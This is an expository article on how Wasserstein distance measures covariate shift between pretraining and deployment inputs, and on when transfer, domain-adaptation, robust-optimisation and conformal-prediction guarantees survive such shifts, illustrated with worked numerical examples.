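# Covariate shift between pretraining and deployment inputs, measured by Wasserstein distance, and when transfer guarantees survive it

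## Pretraining, deployment and the distance between their inputs

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the relation of label to input stays the same. It is common in transfer learning, which means training a model on a large body of data and then adapting it to another task with far fewer examples. For example, a hospital may take a network trained on ordinary photographs and adapt it to tumour scans, which do not look like photographs. Transfer theory tries to bound the error of the adapted model, and much of it assumed that the inputs of both stages follow the same distribution. In *Deep Transfer Learning*, Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024) weakened this assumption by proving a theorem that lets the two input distributions differ, provided that the Wasserstein distance between them is small. The Wasserstein distance (W1) is the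 least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

### Two stages of learning

In pretraining, the upstream stage, a learning algorithm uses n samples to fit a representation h, a function that turns an input into a short vector of features. In the downstream stage, it keeps h and uses only m samples of the task that matters, with m much smaller than n, to fit a head, a simple function that turns the features into a prediction. A linear head on 50 features has 50 weights, which can often be estimated from a few hundred examples. That many would rarely be enough to train a whole image network from scratch.

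Several variants of this scheme are used in practice. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including tuning the representation and head together, freezing the representation and training a new head, and learning only a prompt for an unchanged model. Freezing the representation is the easiest case for theory, because the upstream stage then produces a single fixed function. The survey also describes negative transfer, where knowledge from a dissimilar source makes the downstream result worse.

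Jiao and colleagues learn a representation h from several upstream domains, then freeze it for the downstream task. Upstream, their algorithm fits one shared h together with a sparse linear head for each domain. Downstream, it fits a new linear head on h and may add a function of the raw input to capture what h misses. One of their experiments uses PACS, a set of 9,900 images in seven classes and four styles (art, cartoon, photo and sketch). They hold out one style as the downstream task and pool the other three as upstream data. A sketch and a photo of a dog have the same label, but their pixels have little in common.

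### What can change between the stages

P is the upstream input distribution and Q is the downstream one. Both are marginal distributions, meaning that they describe the inputs without the labels. Under covariate shift, P and Q differ, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits Shimodaira with introducing the notion in 2000. *The Matching Principle* (2026) provides two examples. Switching to a different stain in a laboratory changes the colours of a tissue slide but should not change the pathologist's verdict. Sensor noise alters a wearable device's readings but not whether the wearer is walking or sitting.

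The relation between inputs and labels can also change. Suppose a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which its doctors record hypertension from 140 to 130. The patients are the same, but a reading of 135 is now labelled hypertension. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this concept shift, and Jiao and colleagues call it posterior shift. W1 between P and Q is zero here because the inputs have not changed. In a real deployment, both the inputs and their relation to the labels can change, and W1 between the inputs measures only the change in inputs.

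Transfer theorems usually bound the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the learned predictor minus that of the true or best one. Let the label be x plus noise of variance 0.04, the learned predictor be 0.9x, and the loss be squared error. On inputs spread evenly over [0,1], the learned predictor has an expected loss of about 0.0433. The true function x has an expected loss of 0.04, all of it from noise, so the excess risk is about 0.0033. If large inputs become more common, with density 2x on [0,1], the excess risk rises to 0.005, although neither the predictor nor the relation between input and label has changed.

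Such a change can do more harm when the functions involved are steeper. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of inputs x and y, so f never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, and x² on [0,1] has Lipschitz constant 2. A step from 0 to 1 has none, because two inputs on either side of the step can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay 1 apart.

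An upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant is easy to get. Jiao and colleagues use networks with the activation max(x, 0), which never increases the distance between two inputs, and cap the product of the norms of the layers' weights. This also caps the Lipschitz constant. For two layers with norms 2 and 3, the bound is 6. For twenty layers with norm 2, it is 2²⁰, about a million, though the true constant may be far lower.

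### W1 as the cheapest transport plan

The distance goes back to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781: how to move a pile of earth into a pit of the same volume but another shape with the least work. Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. Picture P as the pile and Q as the pit. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much mass goes from each place x to each place y. Formally it is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X alone has distribution P and Y alone has distribution Q. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, define W1 as the lowest average distance that any such plan achieves:

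W1(P, Q) = the minimum of E‖X − Y‖ over all plans with X ~ P and Y ~ Q.

Moving an amount m over a distance ℓ costs mℓ, as *Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (2026) puts it, hence the name "earth mover's distance." For example, half of the upstream inputs might sit at 0 and half at 1, while a quarter of the downstream inputs sit at 0 and three quarters at 1. The optimal plan moves a quarter of the mass from 0 to 1, so W1 = 0.25. Pairing upstream and downstream inputs independently gives a total transport cost of 0.5, because it moves some mass from 0 to 1 and other mass from 1 to 0.

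The average distance that any valid plan moves mass is an upper bound on W1, so a plan doesn't have to be optimal to show that a shift is small. W1 is also a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only when P and Q coincide, and obeys the triangle inequality. It is finite whenever both distributions have a finite average distance from some fixed point. If all upstream mass sits at one point and all downstream mass at another, W1 is the distance between the points.

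### W1 as a difference in means

There is an equivalent definition that mentions no plans at all. Take a function f with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and compare its mean under P with its mean under Q. W1 is the largest gap that any such function can produce:

W1(P, Q) = the supremum of E f(X) − E f(Y) over all 1-Lipschitz f.

This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual form. One direction of the equality is easy to prove, because for any plan and any 1-Lipschitz f, the gap in means equals E[f(X) − f(Y)], which is at most E‖X − Y‖. The main content of the duality theorem is the other direction, that the gap for the best f equals E‖X − Y‖ under the best plan.

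Transfer theory mostly uses the dual form, because an expected loss is the mean of a function of the input. If that function has Lipschitz constant K, its means under P and Q differ by at most K·W1. The dual also gives lower bounds on W1. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves that W1 is at least the distance between the means of P and Q, and this bound is often enough by itself. A transport plan gives an upper bound on W1 and a test function gives a lower bound, so if the two are equal, their shared value is W1.

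The dual form is also useful for computation. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) trained a neural network to act as f and measure how far generated images were from real ones. Jiao and colleagues do something similar in upstream training, where a penalty pulls the distribution of the learned features towards a uniform one. They also place a condition on the raw inputs of the two stages, which is separate from this penalty.

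### One dimension, and two worked examples

For inputs on a line W1 has a closed formula. Let F(t) be the share of upstream inputs at or below t, and G(t) the share of downstream inputs at or below t. Then

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The formula has a simple reason. To the left of t there is mass F(t) at the start and G(t) at the end, so at least |F(t) − G(t)| must cross the point t. Carrying it across a short stretch dt costs that amount times dt, and the integral adds up the stretches. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) gives the full argument, following a proof that Vallender published in 1974. Panaretos and Zemel add an equivalent recipe: match the smallest inputs with the smallest, the median with the median, the largest with the largest, and average the distances.

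Example A is a translation. Upstream inputs are uniform on [0,1], and downstream inputs are uniform on [δ, 1+δ], with δ between 0 and 1. Moving every input to the right by δ is a valid plan, so W1 is at most δ. The means differ by δ, so W1 is also at least δ and therefore equals δ. The area formula gives the same value. The gap between the curves rises from 0 to δ, stays at δ, and falls back to 0, which encloses an area of δ²/2 + δ(1 − δ) + δ²/2 = δ.

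The optimal plan in example A is not unique. Another optimal plan leaves the overlap [δ, 1] in place and moves the strip [0, δ] to [1, 1+δ]. This moves a mass of δ over a distance of 1, so mass times distance is again δ. Peyré discusses the same situation with intervals of length 2 and shows that a plan is optimal exactly when no mass moves left. So W1 = 0.01 is compatible both with every input moving by 0.01 and with one input in a hundred moving by 1.

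Example B keeps the range of inputs and changes their frequencies. Upstream inputs are again uniform on [0,1], while downstream inputs have density 2x, so inputs near 1 become twice as common and inputs near 0 become rare. F(t) = t and G(t) = t², and the area between them is ∫(t − t²) dt = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The means are 1/2 and 2/3, which also differ by 1/6. An optimal plan sends each x to √x.

Example B is a large shift compared with a small translation. To match it, the translation in example A would have to move the whole interval by a sixth of its length (δ = 1/6). Yet example B adds no new inputs downstream and only changes how often the upstream inputs occur.

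### A small fraction that moves far

Deployment inputs are often mostly familiar, with a few odd ones. Suppose a fraction ε of the inputs moves by a distance D and the rest stay put. The average distance moved is εD, so W1 is at most εD. If a scanner fault displaces 1% of images by a distance of 50, W1 is at most 0.5, the same bound as if every image had moved by 0.5.

The words "at most" are necessary because W1 can be zero even when every input moves. If half of the inputs are at 0 and half at D, and the two halves swap positions, every input moves by D but the distribution stays the same. For a mixture in which a fraction ε of the inputs comes from another distribution R and the rest from P, the dual form shows that W1 between P and the mixture is exactly ε·W1(P, R). For example, replacing a tenth of the inputs in example B's upstream distribution with draws from the density 2x gives W1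 = 1/60.

By the triangle inequality, the total distance after successive shifts is at most the sum of the distances for each shift. Translating all inputs by δ and then moving a fraction ε of them by a distance D gives a total of at most δ + εD.

### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Two other measures of the gap between distributions are common in the literature. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is the average, over inputs from Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is under Q than under P. This divergence is infinite if some set of inputs has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

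That happens in example A for every positive δ, because inputs between 1 and 1+δ never occur upstream. The divergence in the opposite direction is also infinite, because inputs between 0 and δ never occur downstream. W1, however, shrinks to zero as δ does. Guarantees that need a bounded density ratio therefore do not cover even a translation by 0.001, which is a small shift for a guarantee based on W1.

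In example A, total variation stays finite and equals δ, the same as W1, because the intervals still overlap almost entirely. To show that the two measures can differ, Arjovsky and colleagues spread P evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane and Q along a parallel segment at distance θ. Then W1 = θ, but total variation is 1 for every θ above zero, since the segments share no point. Rounding uniform inputs on [0,1] up to the next hundredth has the same effect. It moves them by 0.005 on average, but they all land in a set of a hundred points that had probability zero before, so total variation is again 1.

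| Upstream and downstream inputs | W1 | Total variation | Divergence of Q from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A: uniform on [0,1], translated by δ | δ | δ | infinite |
| Example B: uniform on [0,1], then density 2x | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| Parallel segments at distance θ | θ | 1 | infinite |
| Uniform on [0,1], rounded up to hundredths | 0.005 | 1 | infinite |
| Uniform on [0,1], a random fraction ε translated by D > 1 | εD | ε | infinite |

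On a bounded set of inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if the divergence between a sequence of distributions and its limit goes to zero, so does total variation, and that if total variation goes to zero, so does W1. Neither implication can be reversed in general. In this sense a small W1 is the weakest of the three conditions, so a theorem that needs only a small W1 applies to more shifts. The last row of the table shows why the set must be bounded. With ε = 0.01 and D = 1,000, total variation is 0.01 and W1 is 10.

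### Inputs that never occurred upstream

The definition of covariate shift does not settle whether example A is a case of it. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the probability of a label given an input has a definite value only where inputs occur. In example A, no upstream inputs occur between 1 and 1+δ, so the upstream distribution is compatible with any labels there. The claim that "the label relation stays the same" on that strip is therefore neither true nor false.

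One remedy is to assume that both stages follow a single true function defined on the whole input space. Jiao and colleagues do this with their true representation, which they define on the entire unit cube and assume to be smooth. Upstream data cannot confirm this assumption outside the region they cover.

Chen and Xia redefine the change in labels using an optimal transport plan between the inputs. They compare the labels of each matched pair of inputs and average the differences. This average is defined even where P and Q do not overlap, and it can be estimated from samples. However, it can be positive even when the labeling rule has not changed. In Example A, if the label is x itself in both stages, the matched labels still differ by δ on average.

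A subtler problem is that different optimal plans for W1 can give different values for the change in labels. Suppose the label is sin(2πx), which repeats after a distance of 1. One optimal plan moves the strip [0, δ] a distance of 1, which matches equal labels everywhere and gives a change of zero. Another slides everything by δ, which gives an average change of about 4δ for small δ. Chen and Xia remove the ambiguity by adding an entropy term to the transport cost, which makes the optimal plan unique. When the weight of that term is zero, their measure of covariate shift is W1 itself.

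### Units and metrics

W1 has the same units as the inputs, so its value depends on the choice of units. The same shift has a W1 a hundred times larger in centimetres than in metres. The problem is worse when columns have different units. If a table holds ages in years and incomes in euros, a change of 1,000 euros in everyone's income produces a larger W1 than a change of 20 years in everyone's age, unless the analyst rescales the columns first.

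A bound that multiplies W1 by a Lipschitz constant does not depend on the scale of the inputs. Stretching all inputs by a factor c multiplies W1 by c and divides the Lipschitz constant of the same predictor by c, so the product is unchanged. A value of W1 can therefore be judged small or large only relative to the predictor's Lipschitz constant, or at least to the diameter of the input space.

Dimension also affects the distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers. Brightening every one of them by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. If the metric is instead the largest change in any single coordinate, the distance is 0.01. Jiao and colleagues place their inputs in the cube [0,1]^d, which has a Euclidean diameter of about 388 for images of this size, so a W1 of 3.9 is 1% of the diameter.

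The choice of metric also determines which inputs count as similar. Goyal and Edwards (2025), in *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift*, argue that pixel-level W1 between images measures how much pixel values must change, which is a poor indicator of whether the images show similar objects. They therefore compute W1 between feature vectors from a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. Text also requires choosing a metric, since words have no natural distance between them. Peyré describes a common solution, which represents each word by its embedding, a vector learned by a language model. Replacing a word with a near synonym then moves the mass only a short distance.

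The extreme case is a metric that puts any two different inputs at distance 1. Peyré shows that W1 then equals total variation. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives the same result from the dual form. Under this metric, the 1-Lipschitz functions are those whose values span at most 1, and a function that equals 1 on some set of inputs and 0 elsewhere attains the maximum in the dual.

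Distances between features can miss a shift in the inputs. The features depend on a trained network, often one trained on upstream data, and that network may discard whatever is new in the downstream inputs. For example, if a representation maps every input to the same vector, W1 between features is zero for any P and Q. A small distance between features therefore does not imply a small distance between inputs, and the condition of Jiao and colleagues concerns the inputs.

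### From inputs to features and predictions

In one direction the two distances do control each other. Let g be any function with Lipschitz constant L, for instance a representation or a whole predictor. Write g(P) for the distribution of g(X) when X follows P. Then

W1(g(P), g(Q)) ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

To prove this, let (X, Y) be an optimal plan between P and Q. Then (g(X), g(Y)) is a plan between g(P) and g(Q), and its cost, E‖g(X) − g(Y)‖, is at most L·E‖X − Y‖ = L·W1(P, Q).

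The inequality is tight for the function 3x in example A, which turns a shift of δ into one of 3δ. It can be loose for other functions, because L is the steepest slope and most inputs may lie where the function is less steep. Over the range of example A, the function x² has Lipschitz constant 2(1+δ), so the bound is 2δ(1+δ), twice the true distance of δ(1+δ) after squaring. In example B the bound is also twice the true value, 1/3 compared with 1/6.

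Without a Lipschitz constant, the W1 distance between inputs does not bound the shift in outputs. In the example of the parallel segments at distance θ, a classifier could output 0 on the first segment's side and 1 on the other's, with a sharp step between them. Its output would always be 0 upstream and 1 downstream, so an input shift of θ would produce an output shift of 1, even if θ were a millionth. Any guarantee in terms of W1 therefore needs some limit on the steepness of the functions through which the shift passes.

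### Small changes to every input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is small in some chosen metric and that an attacker selects to raise the model's loss. If the attacker may move each input by at most ε, pairing every original input with its altered version gives a transport plan in which no pair is further apart than ε. The average distance is then also at most ε, so W1 ≤ ε between the original and altered input distributions. This bound holds whatever method the attacker uses, and it also covers harmless changes of the same size, such as noise or compression.

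The converse fails because W1 limits only the average displacement. A shift with W1 equal to ε may move one input in a hundred by 100ε. A different distance, W∞, captures the attacker's limit exactly. Peyré defines it by taking the largest displacement in each transport plan and finding the smallest such value over all plans. W1 is never larger than W∞. Peyré also shows that, among all distributions within W∞ distance ε of a finite sample, the highest expected loss occurs when every sample point moves to the worst place within ε of itself. Adversarial training is meant to reduce this worst-case loss.

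In example A both distances are δ, because every input moves by δ. In example B they differ. The plan that sends x to √x moves inputs by 1/6 on average and by at most 1/4, at x = 1/4, and no other plan has a smaller maximum. A bound that holds for all downstream distributions within a W1 distance of 1/6 covers example B and every attack of size 1/6 that does not change the true labels. A test that perturbs each input by up to 1/6 does not cover example B, because some inputs there move farther than 1/6.

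## Guarantees for a predictor that is not retrained

A small W1 already yields a guarantee for a model that goes into use exactly as upstream training left it. Let ℓ(x) be the predictor's expected loss at input x, averaged over the labels that x can have. Under covariate shift this function is the same at both stages. If ℓ has Lipschitz constant L, then

downstream loss ≤ upstream loss + L · W1(P, Q).

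This follows directly from the dual form of W1, because the two losses are the means of ℓ under P and Q. For the same reason, the loss cannot fall by more than L·W1 either.

For the earlier predictor 0.9x, with labels equal to x plus noise of variance 0.04, the expected squared error at x is 0.04 + 0.01x². The slope of this function on [0,1] is at most 0.02. In example B, where the input distribution changes from uniform to density 2x, the upstream loss is 0.0433 and W1 is 1/6. The bound on downstream loss is therefore 0.0433 + 0.02/6, or about 0.0467. The true downstream loss is 0.045.

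The bound is exact when the loss increases at its maximum rate, L, along every move in the transport plan. If the example has no noise and the loss is absolute error, the loss at x is 0.1x and L = 0.1. When the inputs shift from uniform to density 2x, the average loss rises from 0.05 upstream to 0.0667 downstream, which equals the bound, 0.05 + 0.1/6. For the opposite shift, the average loss falls to 0.05, but the bound is 0.083.

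L depends on both the predictor and the true labels. A predictor that always outputs 0 has slope 0, but if the label is 3x, its absolute error is 3x and L is 3. An analyst usually has only separate limits on the slopes of the predictor and the true function, and must add them. For 0.9x and x, those limits sum to 1.9, although the difference between the two functions has a slope of only 0.1. Using 1.9 instead of 0.1 raises L for the squared error from 0.02 to 0.38 and the bound in example B from 0.0467 to 0.107.

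### Error rates and margins

The bound does not apply directly to a classifier's error rate. The 0–1 loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it jumps at the decision boundary and has no Lipschitz constant.

One remedy is a surrogate, a loss that is never below the 0–1 loss but changes gradually. Let the margin be the score that the classifier gives the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and suppose that moving an input changes its margin by at most K times the distance. Choose a width γ. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of 0 or less, 0 for margins of γ or more, and a straight line in between, so its Lipschitz constant is K/γ. This gives

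downstream error ≤ share of upstream inputs with margin below γ + (K/γ) · W,

where W is the transport distance. Suppose K = 2 and W = 0.01, and 6% of upstream inputs have margins below 0.2. The bound is then 6% + 10% = 16%. If 10% have margins below 0.5, choosing γ = 0.5 gives 10% + 4% = 14%. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is also a surrogate. When the classifier is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy measured in bits is at least 1.

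W has to be computed over labelled examples here, because a margin depends on the label. In *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023) set the distance between two examples to infinity if their labels differ, so only examples with the same label can be matched. They then prove the fixed-predictor bound for a classifier on the features of a pretrained encoder. The resulting Wasserstein distance is never smaller than W1 between the inputs, and it is infinite whenever the class frequencies change. In example B, suppose an input is labelled positive when x exceeds 1/2. The share of positive examples rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the label-preserving distance is infinite even though W1 is 1/6. Mehra and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the classes until their proportions match.

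Without a surrogate, the error rate can still be bounded if few inputs lie close to the boundary. Each correctly classified input has a distance it must move, with its label unchanged, before the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose that the density of these distances upstream is at most M. The smallest shift that makes the classifier get a further share q of the inputs wrong moves those nearest the boundary. In the worst case, these lie between 0 and q/M away from it, so the shift must be at least q²/(2M). A shift of size W can therefore add at most √(2M·W) to the error rate. With M = 1, a shift of only 0.005 may add ten percentage points, and the shift must be four times smaller to halve that increase.

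### Bounds with a joint-error term

Domain adaptation is the setting in which a learner has labelled upstream data but only unlabelled downstream inputs. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for it that needs no limit on the slope of the true labelling function f. They consider a class of predictors with outputs between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most K, and define the error of h as the mean of |h(x) − f(x)|. For every h in the class,

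downstream error ≤ upstream error + 2K · W1(P, Q) + λ.

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of upstream and downstream error that a single predictor in the class can achieve. Let h* be that predictor. The downstream error of h is at most the downstream error of h* plus the average downstream gap |h − h*|. Since both predictors have slopes of at most K, the gap has a slope of at most 2K, so its downstream average exceeds its upstream average by at most 2K·W1. The upstream average is at most the upstream error of h plus that of h*. Since the two errors of h* add up to λ, the downstream error of h is at most its upstream error plus 2K·W1 + λ.

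The proof compares h with h*, not with f, so f can be arbitrarily steep, but its steepness increases λ. Suppose f is 0 below 1/2 and 1 above it, and shift uniform inputs by δ as in example A. The best predictor with slope K is a straight ramp centred on 1/2, with an error of 1/(4K) at each stage, so λ = 1/(2K). A larger K lowers λ but raises 2Kδ, and their sum is smallest at K = 1/(2√δ), where it equals 2√δ. For δ = 0.01, this gives K = 5 and a bound of 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25 for the ramp, whose true downstream error is 0.05.

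A year earlier, Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, had proved a similar bound under different assumptions. They measure the distance between inputs with a kernel, a similarity function that implicitly maps each input to a vector. They assume that the loss is a linear function of this vector with norm at most 1. Such a loss has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in the kernel distance, so no factor K appears. Their bound also uses W1 between the two samples in place of W1 between the unknown distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, for N upstream and N′ downstream inputs,

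downstream error ≤ upstream error + sample W1 + c(1/√N + 1/√N′) + λ,

where c is slightly above √(1.42·log(1/δ)). For 95% confidence, 10,000 upstream inputs and 1,000 downstream ones, the sampling term is about 0.09. The theorem applies only above a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs.

A learner can measure the upstream error from labelled data and the sample W1 from inputs alone, but λ depends on downstream labels. Suppose P and Q are identical and some predictor in the class is perfect upstream. Then λ is 0 if the downstream labels follow the same rule, and 1 if they are all reversed, because every predictor's two errors then sum to 1. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only those inputs can distinguish the cases. Shen and colleagues exclude such reversals by assuming one labelling function for both stages. Even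 then, λ includes the error on downstream inputs that never occurred upstream, for which no labels exist. Redko and colleagues left estimating λ from labelled samples to future work, and they warn that moving upstream inputs onto downstream ones to shrink W1 can increase λ.

A few downstream labels weaken the dependence on W1 and λ. Redko and colleagues analyse a predictor that minimises a weighted average of the two empirical errors, with weight w on the downstream one. Their bound on its excess over the best downstream error multiplies W1 and λ by 2(1 − w), so both terms vanish at w = 1. But relying only on the few downstream labels increases the sampling error. If 1% of the labelled examples come from downstream, the leading sampling term is ten times larger at w = 1 than at w = 0.01.

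*Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) places the result of Redko and colleagues among bounds that differ mainly in how they measure the gap between the inputs. Redko and colleagues argue that their bound is tighter than those based on total variation, because W1 is at most the diameter of the input space times total variation. That comparison leaves out L, the slope of the loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the increase in loss is at most the total variation, so W1 gives the better bound only when L·W1 is smaller than total variation. In example B this requires L to be below 1.5. For uniform inputs rounded up to the next hundredth, total variation is 1 and W1 is 0.005, so L only has to be below 200.

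### The worst loss within a radius

The downstream distribution is often unknown when training ends. Distributionally robust optimisation therefore covers every distribution Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ ρ, for a fixed radius ρ. It computes a predictor's highest expected loss over these distributions, and training minimises that loss.

A search over all distributions looks intractable, but a dual form reduces it to a search over one number, t, which acts as a price per unit of distance:

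worst loss = the minimum over t ≥ 0 of { tρ + E sup_y [ ℓ(y) − t‖X − y‖ ] }, with X ~ P.

If deployment inputs lie within Wasserstein distance ρ of pretraining inputs, the expected loss is at most inf_{t ≥ 0} { tρ + E sup_y [ℓ(y) − t‖X − y‖] }. The supremum moves each pretraining input X to the point y that maximizes the loss minus t times the distance moved. To prove the bound, take any plan that moves X to Y with average distance at most ρ, and write E ℓ(Y) = E[ℓ(Y) − t‖X − Y‖] + t·E‖X − Y‖. For every t ≥ 0, the first term is at most the expected supremum and the second is at most tρ. Under mild conditions on ℓ, the bound equals the worst-case expected loss.

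If t is at least L, moving an input never raises its loss by more than t times the distance moved, so every input stays where it is. Setting t = L therefore gives the earlier bound, upstream loss plus Lρ. A smaller t may give a lower value. For example, the predictor 0.9x has excess loss 0.01x². With uniform upstream inputs, ρ = 1/6 and all inputs confined to [0,1], the worst distribution moves every input above 0.42 to 1 and leaves the rest alone. Its excess loss is 0.0060, compared with 0.0067 for the Lipschitz bound and 0.005 for the shift in example B. The worst distribution puts 58% of its mass on a single point. Few real deployments would do this, so the method can guard against shifts that will never happen.

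In some models the Lipschitz bound is the exact worst case. Suppose the predictor is linear, w·x, the loss is absolute error, the labels stay fixed, and inputs may move anywhere in space. The loss can then grow at rate ‖w‖ however far an input moves. The supremum is infinite for any dual multiplier below ‖w‖, so the worst loss is exactly the upstream loss plus ρ‖w‖. For w = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the added term is 0.5. Robust training of this model is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on ‖w‖, the predictor's Lipschitz constant. For deep networks the penalty is only an upper bound on the effect of a shift, and finding the worst shifted input y for each original input is a hard optimisation problem.

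The radius has to cover the chance difference between the training sample and P, as well as the difference between P and Q caused by changed conditions. By the triangle inequality, a radius equal to the sum of the two distances is enough. The concentration theorem that Redko and colleagues use gives about 0.02 for the chance part, with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence. However, for inputs with ten coordinates, it requires a sample size of more than 10²⁰ times an unspecified constant. Estimating the part due to changed conditions requires information from outside the training data, such as the known drift of a sensor or unlabelled downstream inputs. Practitioners may also pick the radius that works best on a held-out shifted dataset, but this gives no guarantee for the next shift. In the linear model, too large a radius shrinks w towards zero, and the predictor stops using its inputs.

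### Networks with huge or unknown slopes

The main objection to all these bounds is that nobody knows a useful L for a deep network. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) write in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that the Lipschitz constant "becomes extremely large for deep networks." For twenty layers of norm 2, the bound on L is about a million, so W1 would have to be below one ten-millionth for the guarantee to limit the added loss to 0.1.

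Shen and colleagues reply that a network's linear maps and activation functions are all Lipschitz and that regularisation keeps the weights small, so K "will not be too large." This shows that K is finite but does not give its value. Even the exact value would be the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions where data never occur.

A stronger approach is to limit the slope of the loss during training. Mehra and colleagues do this for a classifier on frozen features by adding a penalty whenever the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is longer than a chosen τ. The penalty applies only at the training points, so it encourages the limit there but does not prove that it holds elsewhere. For a linear head, the slope of the cross-entropy is provably at most √2 times the norm of the weight matrix. If that norm is 2, a label-preserving shift of 0.05 in the features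 raises the loss by at most about 0.14. A bound in terms of the raw inputs also requires a limit on the slope of the encoder.

Limiting the slope can reduce accuracy, as Mehra and colleagues acknowledge. A predictor that must go from 0 to 1 between two classes a distance g apart needs a slope of at least 1/g. If the classes touch, as in the ramp example, every Lipschitz predictor makes some error near the boundary.

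### Certified accuracy through random inputs

Kumar and colleagues randomise the network's input and leave its Lipschitz constant unchanged. They replace each image x with a random variant, such as x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and classify that variant once. Let a(x) be the probability that the answer is correct. For any network and any two images with the same label, the two values of a differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the images' variants. For Gaussian noise and images at distance r, this total variation distance is erf(r/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function.

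To pass from pairs of images to distributions, they take a transport plan that preserves labels and average this bound over it. Because erf is concave for positive r, the average is at most its value at the average distance. For every shift of size W,

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − erf(W/(2√2σ)).

A shift of a tenth of σ lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of σ lowers it by at most 38. Randomising the input makes the accuracy function Lipschitz with a constant of about 0.4/σ, even if the network's output is discontinuous. A larger σ means more noise, which flattens this function but also makes the images harder to classify.

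Kumar and colleagues also use non-Euclidean distances, defined through image transformations such as multiplying the red, green and blue channels by different powers of two. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest parameter change that turns one into the other, or infinity if no such change exists. A large change of colour can therefore count as a small shift, but the certificate covers only changes that the chosen transformation can produce.

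The experiments used a 110-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To protect against hue shifts, the method rotated the hue of each image by a random angle. Two images that differ only in hue then produce the same distribution of randomized images, so the certified accuracy, 87.9%, does not fall as the Wasserstein distance grows. For colour shifts, keeping one randomly chosen colour channel had the same effect, with a certified accuracy of 87.1%. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples, at 99.9% confidence, took about 25 seconds.

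The certificate also covers an attacker whose average perturbation is limited but who concentrates it on the most vulnerable images. Kumar and colleagues simulated such an attacker by perturbing only images that a small change could turn into errors. The undefended network's accuracy under this attack fell well below the certified accuracy of the randomised one. In another test, they trained networks on images that an adversary had altered to make them useless for training. With randomised inputs, accuracy on clean images stayed close to accuracy on the altered ones, but overall accuracy dropped substantially. They note that such fixed distances may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather.

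### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee for a fixed predictor. It outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The method scores each held-out calibration example by how badly the predictor fits its label, using a measure such as the absolute error. For 90% coverage, it then finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is within the threshold. The coverage guarantee holds for any predictor if the calibration and deployment examples come from the same distribution.

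After a shift, the share of scores within the threshold may change. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls this change the coverage gap and bounds it by √(2M·W1), where W1 is the distance between the calibration and deployment scores and M is the highest density of the calibration scores. The same square root appears in the bound on the error rate because coverage depends on a threshold just as the error rate depends on a boundary. Under covariate shift, W1 between the scores is at most κ times W1 between the inputs, where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the score. With M = κ = 1 and an input shift of 0.005, a prediction set built for 90% coverage may cover only 80%.

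Xu and colleagues use the bound to design a training method that weights the calibration scores by estimated density ratios, to correct for the shift in inputs, and adds the remaining W1 distance between scores to the training loss. They tested it on six regression datasets covering aerofoil noise, traffic speed and the spread of epidemics, with each test set an unknown mixture of the training domains. Over target coverages from 10% to 90%, the method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2% on average, and its sets were 37% smaller than those of a method designed for the worst mixture. Its sets were larger than ordinary conformal sets because the extra loss term makes the predictor less accurate. On the Seattle traffic data, weighting alone gave worse coverage than no correction. The worst-case method is meant to keep coverage for every mixture, while the 3.2% gap was measured only on these datasets.

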